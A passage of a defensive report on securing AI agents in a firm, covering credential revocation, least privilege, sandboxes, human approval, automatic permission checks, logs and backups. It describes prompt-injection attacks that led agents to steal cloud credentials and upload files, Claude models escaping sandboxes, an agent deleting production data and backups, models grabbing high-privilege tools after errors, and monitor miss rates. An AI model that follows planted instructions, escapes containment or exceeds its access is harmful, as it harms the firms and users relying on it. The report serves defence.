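Sub-agents are hardest to stop when nobody knows about their tokens. If a sub-agent gets its token by exchange, the server has a record of it. But some formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a narrower copy of its token without contacting the server. This is faster in a large network of agents, but the server can't revoke copies it has no record of. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. For example, a credential limited to three drafts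 can't be used to produce a fourth, even if it is revoked late. The six agencies are stricter and would prohibit unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

When a firm revokes an agent's access, it also has to notify the outside services the agent uses. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one organisation to tell another about a security event, such as a disabled account. OpenID Provider Commands let a login service instruct an application to end an account's access. Both work only with services that support them, so the firm should note in the agent's record which vendors it must contact by hand.

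South warns that revoking an agent's access may leave its identity in place, including its registration and trust relationships, which an attacker could later revive. SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, lets a company delete all of an employee's accounts when they leave. An experimental extension would do the same for agents. A company can test any revocation method by disabling a copy of the agent in the test environment and timing how long its requests continue to succeed.

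### When nobody knows what an agent will need

The invoice agent is fairly easy to restrict because it always does the same job, but a general office or coding assistant might do anything its user asks. Booth and colleagues ask commenters how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces the problem to the assumption, which underlies sixty years of access control, that trusted code fixes the set of requests in advance. The access an agent needs depends instead on a plan that it makes and revises as it works.

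*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code.

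Even a single task may not have one right set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looks for the smallest sets that would allow each of a collection of tasks, meaning sets from which nothing can be removed without making the task fail. It finds several such sets for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph and 3.2% of those in Google's services. To find a colleague's phone number, for instance, an agent might need access to either the user's contacts or the staff directory. Someone then has to decide which is less sensitive, and official ratings may not help. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which software can make requests) and another that reaches 355.

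An agent with a choice of tools won't reliably pick the least powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

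Temporary errors made the models much more likely to choose high-privilege tools they didn't need. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 more after trying two. Temporary failures are common in real systems, and each one is an occasion for an agent to use access it doesn't need. Some of GPT-5.2's choices look understandable, since an employee who got two connection errors might also try the administrator's tool. Telling the models to prefer low-privilege tools helped only a little once errors occurred, but additional training reduced the problem substantially.

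Over-privilege persists in newer models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a test called FORTIS found substantial over-privilege in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One response is just-in-time access, where the agent starts with few permissions and gets more for a short time when it needs them. The six agencies recommend this for privileged actions. It is hard to decide who should grant the extra permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. At that rate, asking people for approval restricts an agent very little.

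Their alternative, elastic least privilege, gives the agent a budget. Extra access uses up the budget for as long as the agent holds it, and more powerful access uses it faster. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The rate also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a session with one of the three risky properties would use the budget at 1.5 times the normal rate, and a session with two would use it at three times the rate. The system would refuse the third property regardless of how much budget remained.

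A separate program issues the access and enforces the budget, so the agent can't simply ignore the limit. Properties also stay with the session after the agent gives the access back, because the agent still has whatever it read. The design is sensible, but it is a proposal that leaves open how well it works in practice.

A firm can also let an agent work under observation for a month, list the permissions it used and remove the rest. This can remove most of an agent's permissions, since one analysis that Parkinson and colleagues cite found that identities used only 1% of theirs. But a month's log may omit a task that occurs only at year end. And if agents often choose powerful tools unnecessarily, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, the log will include permissions that the agent used but did not need. A reviewer should therefore check whether a narrower permission would have been enough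 in each case.

Task-based permissions are the most restrictive. The agent gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) gives the example of an agent registering for an app, which may read email to find the verification code but can't send or forward any. If a hidden instruction in the mailbox tells the agent to forward messages, the request fails because the task doesn't include sending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a variant called MiniScope that chooses permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan.

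In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how well an agent's permissions can be limited to those its task needs, using 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, then tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if the model predicted that the task needed it and the department's role allowed it.

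Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The exposure score counts those losses as improvements, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. No version met Noyan's standard for deployment, which included denying needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied needed permissions in 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

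The predictions also depend on an honest description of the task. Noyan acknowledges that the model would grant too much access if an attacker could alter the description. A firm using this method should therefore base the prediction only on the employee's request, not on emails or web pages.

Fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions are harder to manipulate, but they were imprecise when Noyan applied them before a task began. Without task predictions to narrow the permissions first, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, though the study didn't test this.

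For the invoice agent, a fixed list of permissions is simpler than any of these methods and probably safer. For a general assistant, task-based permissions look promising, but their error rate is still too high to enforce them without a quick way to correct mistakes. If an employee gave an assistant 20 tasks a day and 23% of them lacked a permission they needed, four or five would stall, and the employee would soon ask for the broad token back.

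## Isolation, human approval, logging and recovery

Even with narrower credentials, the invoice agent could follow instructions hidden in an invoice and draft a false payment of €4,900, using a valid token and staying within every limit. The firm therefore also needs controls that work even when the credentials permit the action.

### What a sandbox restricts

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program can do, regardless of the model's output. *Beyond permission prompts*, from Anthropic, describes one for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working directory. Its network traffic goes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved addresses. The limits also cover every process the agent starts, so it can't avoid them by writing and running a script.

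An agent's access to both files and the network needs limits. Otherwise, an agent hijacked by hidden text could send a developer's SSH keys to an attacker, or change files outside its directory to escape the sandbox and reach the network. Some products offer finer control over file access. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

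A sandbox protects better against a coding agent than against the invoice agent. At PocketOS, it could have kept Cursor's agent away from the token in an unrelated file, or blocked its connection to Railway's deletion service. Any harm from the invoice agent would happen in the finance system, which is on another computer and reached through a connection the sandbox has to allow.

### Outbound network limits

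In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an agent could be used to steal data by emailing a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like an ordinary task, but one step told the agent to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences against hostile content had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the theft.

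An agent restricted to a list of approved addresses can still leak data through an approved address. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain both hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's new proxy also checks that each request uses the session's own token.

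The invoice agent's proxy would need to allow traffic to the mail, purchasing and finance systems and the model provider. Someone outside the company may well have an account with the same mail provider, so the proxy should check which account each request uses as well as its destination.

### Containers and virtual machines

Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, said at CrowdStrike's conference that containers "are not adequate as a security boundary for an agent", Columbus reports. Moses wants the infrastructure to enforce limits instead of relying on the agent's reasoning.

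The likely technical reason is that an ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the same machine, so a kernel flaw can let code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so escaping it usually requires a further flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. This matters more for agents than for most programs because agents write and run new code as they work. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

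Moses's statement is probably too broad, though. Anthropic runs code from its chat product in containers reinforced with gVisor, software that adds a barrier between the code and the kernel. Across its products, the standard isolation tools held up, and the failures were in software Anthropic had built around them. A small firm should choose a widely used isolation product rather than build its own.

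Stronger isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. When Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, any failure at startup made it unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

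### Separating reading from acting

Organizations can also separate the part of an agent that reads untrusted text from the part that can act, as in the earlier suggestion to split the invoice agent in two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

CaMeL, a research design from 2025, isolates an agent's plan from the data it reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or documents and extracts values such as an amount. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any step that breaks a fixed policy. Hidden text in an email can still produce a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

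Such a system completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. It does poorly when the right next step depends on what a document says, as with the request "deal with whatever this supplier is asking for". The design works better for invoice processing because the steps rarely change: read the invoice, find the order, compare them, then draft a payment or ask a clerk.

The extracted values still need checking against the purchase order, as in the two-agent version. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw text just because the output comes from inside the system.

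### Human approval

The six agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions require approval. An agent that had mistaken a live database for a test copy would have no reason to ask for approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval for actions where errors have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it.

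For the invoice agent, the list would include releasing a payment, sending an email outside the firm and changing a supplier's bank details. It shouldn't include looking up an order, because unnecessary requests make people more likely to approve later ones without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

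The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The rate may be considerably higher among people guarding their own data, but the decline within a session is consistent with reviewers getting tired.

One remedy is for agents to ask for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests people read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

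The clerk at the invented firm has about 50 payments to release each working day. A fixed program could compare each draft with its purchase order and the supplier's bank details on file. The clerk could then release the matching drafts as a batch and spend the time saved on the rest. The approval screen should show data taken directly from the finance system, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary. Approval of each payment should apply only to its exact amount and recipient, and lapse if either changes.

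### Automatic checks

Software can also approve or refuse an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews actions before they run. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive there.

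On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

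The automatic check's results vary greatly with the test. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found a miss rate of 81% in 128 scenarios that varied how precisely the user described the task, how much damage an action could do and how risky it was. The check also wrongly blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions. Blocking an obviously dangerous command is much easier than judging whether a vague request covers a particular deletion. Some misses may also occur because Claude Code allows file edits inside the project without running the check.

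The 81% came from a version using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both the models and the checks have changed since. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reruns the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. It mainly finds that automatic checks work better when given an explicit statement of what the user authorised. For the invoice agent, "create drafts for invoices that match an open order" would be a better statement than "handle supplier invoices".

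Other filters scan what an agent reads for malicious instructions. They stop many simple attacks but fail against determined attackers, who can keep rewording an instruction until it works. Models' own resistance to such instructions has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt.

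Newer defences do better in some tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three newer Claude models running with the automatic check. But the testers had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks adapted to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

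### Automatic pauses and false alarms

An automatic pause stops an agent when its behaviour crosses a limit. The limit can be a fixed rule, such as no more than three drafts for one supplier in an hour, or a baseline of its normal behaviour. The six agencies recommend both, and also recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Baselines flag anything unusual, including a genuine rush of invoices at the end of the quarter. They can also miss an attacker who adds one false draft a day. A fixed rule is easier to explain and test, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

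Even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the invoice agent takes five actions for each of its 1,000 monthly invoices, and the firm uses a check as accurate as Anthropic's. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 20 of the 5,000 actions would trigger a false alarm, roughly one every working day. If one action that month were harmful, the check would probably catch it, but staff would see that alarm among the 20 or so false ones. If every alarm stopped all payments until someone investigated, the accounts team would soon want the check switched off.

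Claude Code therefore first blocks only the individual action and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person. Anthropic says the program ends if no person is available. The fictional firm could adopt similar stages, but stop the agent immediately after a few events that should never happen, such as an attempt to alter the audit log.

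A pause also needs to take effect quickly, because the agent can keep creating false drafts until it does. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an Enterprise Management Associates survey in which 32.2% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that the survey covered 202 IT and security leaders and that Cequence Security, a vendor, was a partner in the research.

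### Logs that the agent can't edit

If a false payment gets through, the firm has to establish which agent made it, with which credential, and for whom. Practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed also wanted to know how the agent had logged in and which permissions were active at the time. A useful log entry for the chair invoice might contain the following:

| What to record | Example | What it helps establish |
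|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | AG-011, run 20417 | Which agent acted, and in which piece of work |
| Credential | The finance token's reference number, never the token itself | Whether a copied credential could be responsible |
| Person or trigger | Supplier's email; no employee made the request | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Active permissions | Create drafts up to €5,000 | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
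| Content read | References to stored copies of the email, invoice and order | Whether hostile or false text influenced the agent |
| Action and values | Draft payment of €3,800 to the chair supplier | What the agent tried to do |
| Approval | The clerk's name, the time and what the screen showed | Who released the payment, and on what information |
| Result | The finance system's entry number | What has to be reversed |

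The content an agent read can be the only evidence of prompt injection, but it is easy to leave out of the logs. Anthropic notes that without this content, the log of a successful attack shows only an authorised request. Saving everything makes the logs very large, so the firm could store each document once and refer to it by number.

Elsayed and Jones's interviewees thought decision traces, which include the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, were often more important than logs of inputs and outputs. The tool calls are good evidence of what the agent did, but the written reasoning is weaker evidence of why, as with the "confession" from Cursor's agent.

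The agent must not be able to change the logs. A hijacked agent could delete the evidence, and even one working as intended might delete old logs to free up space. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. In practice, the finance system and the proxy should write the entries and send them to storage under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The agent can supply its own notes, but the firm should store them separately and compare them with the other records.

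Logs can also carry an attack to another agent. After Anthropic's test with the stolen cloud credentials, staff shared the malicious prompt in an internal Slack discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. An agent that helps investigate incidents should therefore treat log entries as untrusted text.

### Backups, staged deletion and rollback

Backups limit the damage only if the agent can't delete them too, as the agent at PocketOS did. The firm should keep at least one copy in a separate account whose credentials aren't on any computer the agent uses. It should also practise restoring that copy, since an untested backup may be incomplete or months old.

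With staged deletion, when an agent deletes a record, the system hides it and keeps it for a set period before a separate process removes it permanently. The agent's credential allows it to hide the record but not to remove it permanently. The period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. With Railway's 48-hour window, a deletion on Friday evening would become permanent on Sunday evening, before anyone returned to the office.

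Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Restoring the whole finance database to last night's copy would remove the false drafts, but also everything staff had entered since. If the log lists every entry AG-011 made, the firm can reverse those entries and keep the rest.

The firm may also need to roll back the agent. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in the agent's saved memory and working files load again each time the agent starts, so the firm should check both before restarting it.

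None of these methods can take back a sent email or leaked data, or reliably recover a payment. The best protection is a delay before such actions take effect. The firm could hold outgoing messages for 30 minutes and send released payments to the bank once a day, to give staff time to cancel them. Once a message or payment has gone out, the firm can only limit the consequences, for example by sending a correction or asking the bank to recall the money.

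### How many firms use these controls

In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey of 116 enterprises, which Columbus cites, 18% (about 21) isolate their highest-risk agents and 8% (about nine) combine isolation with enforced permissions. VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports that 65% enforce agents' permissions.

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* explains the method for the previous month's survey, which asked the same kind of question. The survey covered 107 organisations with more than 100 employees, two thirds of which had 1,000 or fewer. Respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample, and VentureBeat describes the results as a directional signal. Respondents could select several answers, including that they monitored their agents, enforced permissions or isolated the riskiest agents in sandboxes.

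In June, 30% said they isolated their "highest-risk" agents. The fall to 18% within a month is more likely to reflect a different mix of respondents than companies removing their sandboxes, and a change in the wording could also have contributed. Companies may also disagree about which agents are "highest-risk" and what counts as isolation. The surveys indicate that isolation is less common than permission controls, but they don't establish precisely how common it is.

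Figures for the other controls are similarly rough. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every agent action. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers a survey by the vendor Salt Security, which found that only 12.5% fully track what their agents do and 17.5% can interrupt them automatically. Differences in who answered and how the question was worded probably explain much of the gap between 49% and 12.5%.

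Some companies may be growing more cautious about letting agents act without human approval. In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents allowed some production changes without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). One month's change in a survey like this is weak evidence of a trend.

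### Matching controls to causes

The table shows how these controls and the credential limits from the previous section apply to the six causes of damage: plain mistakes, reckless pursuit of a task, prompt injection, confused deputies, stolen credentials and compromised tools.

| Control | Causes it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials and rate limits | Reduce the possible damage from all six | Harmful actions within the limits |
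| File and process limits | Mistakes, recklessness, prompt injection and compromised tools on the agent's own computer | Confused deputies, stolen credentials used elsewhere, and harm in remote systems |
| Outbound network limits | Data theft through prompt injection or a compromised tool; reckless uploads | Theft through an approved service; mistakes and confused deputies inside approved systems |
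| Separating reading from acting | Prompt injection, including hostile text from a compromised tool | Mistakes, false but plausible data, confused deputies and stolen credentials |
| Human approval | Mistakes, recklessness, prompt injection and confused deputies, if the approver reads the request | Errors the approver shares, reflex approvals, and thieves who bypass the agent, unless the target system requires approval too |
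| Automatic checks and pauses | Recklessness, prompt injection and unusual use of a stolen credential or compromised tool | Harm that looks normal or happens slowly; confused deputies, if the check ignores the requester's rights |
| Filters for malicious instructions | Simple prompt injection | Determined attackers and the other five causes |
| Logs the agent can't edit | Help to trace all six | The damage itself, and attribution where agents share a key |
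| Separate backups, staged deletion and rollback | Deleted or altered data, whatever the cause | Leaked data, sent emails and completed payments |
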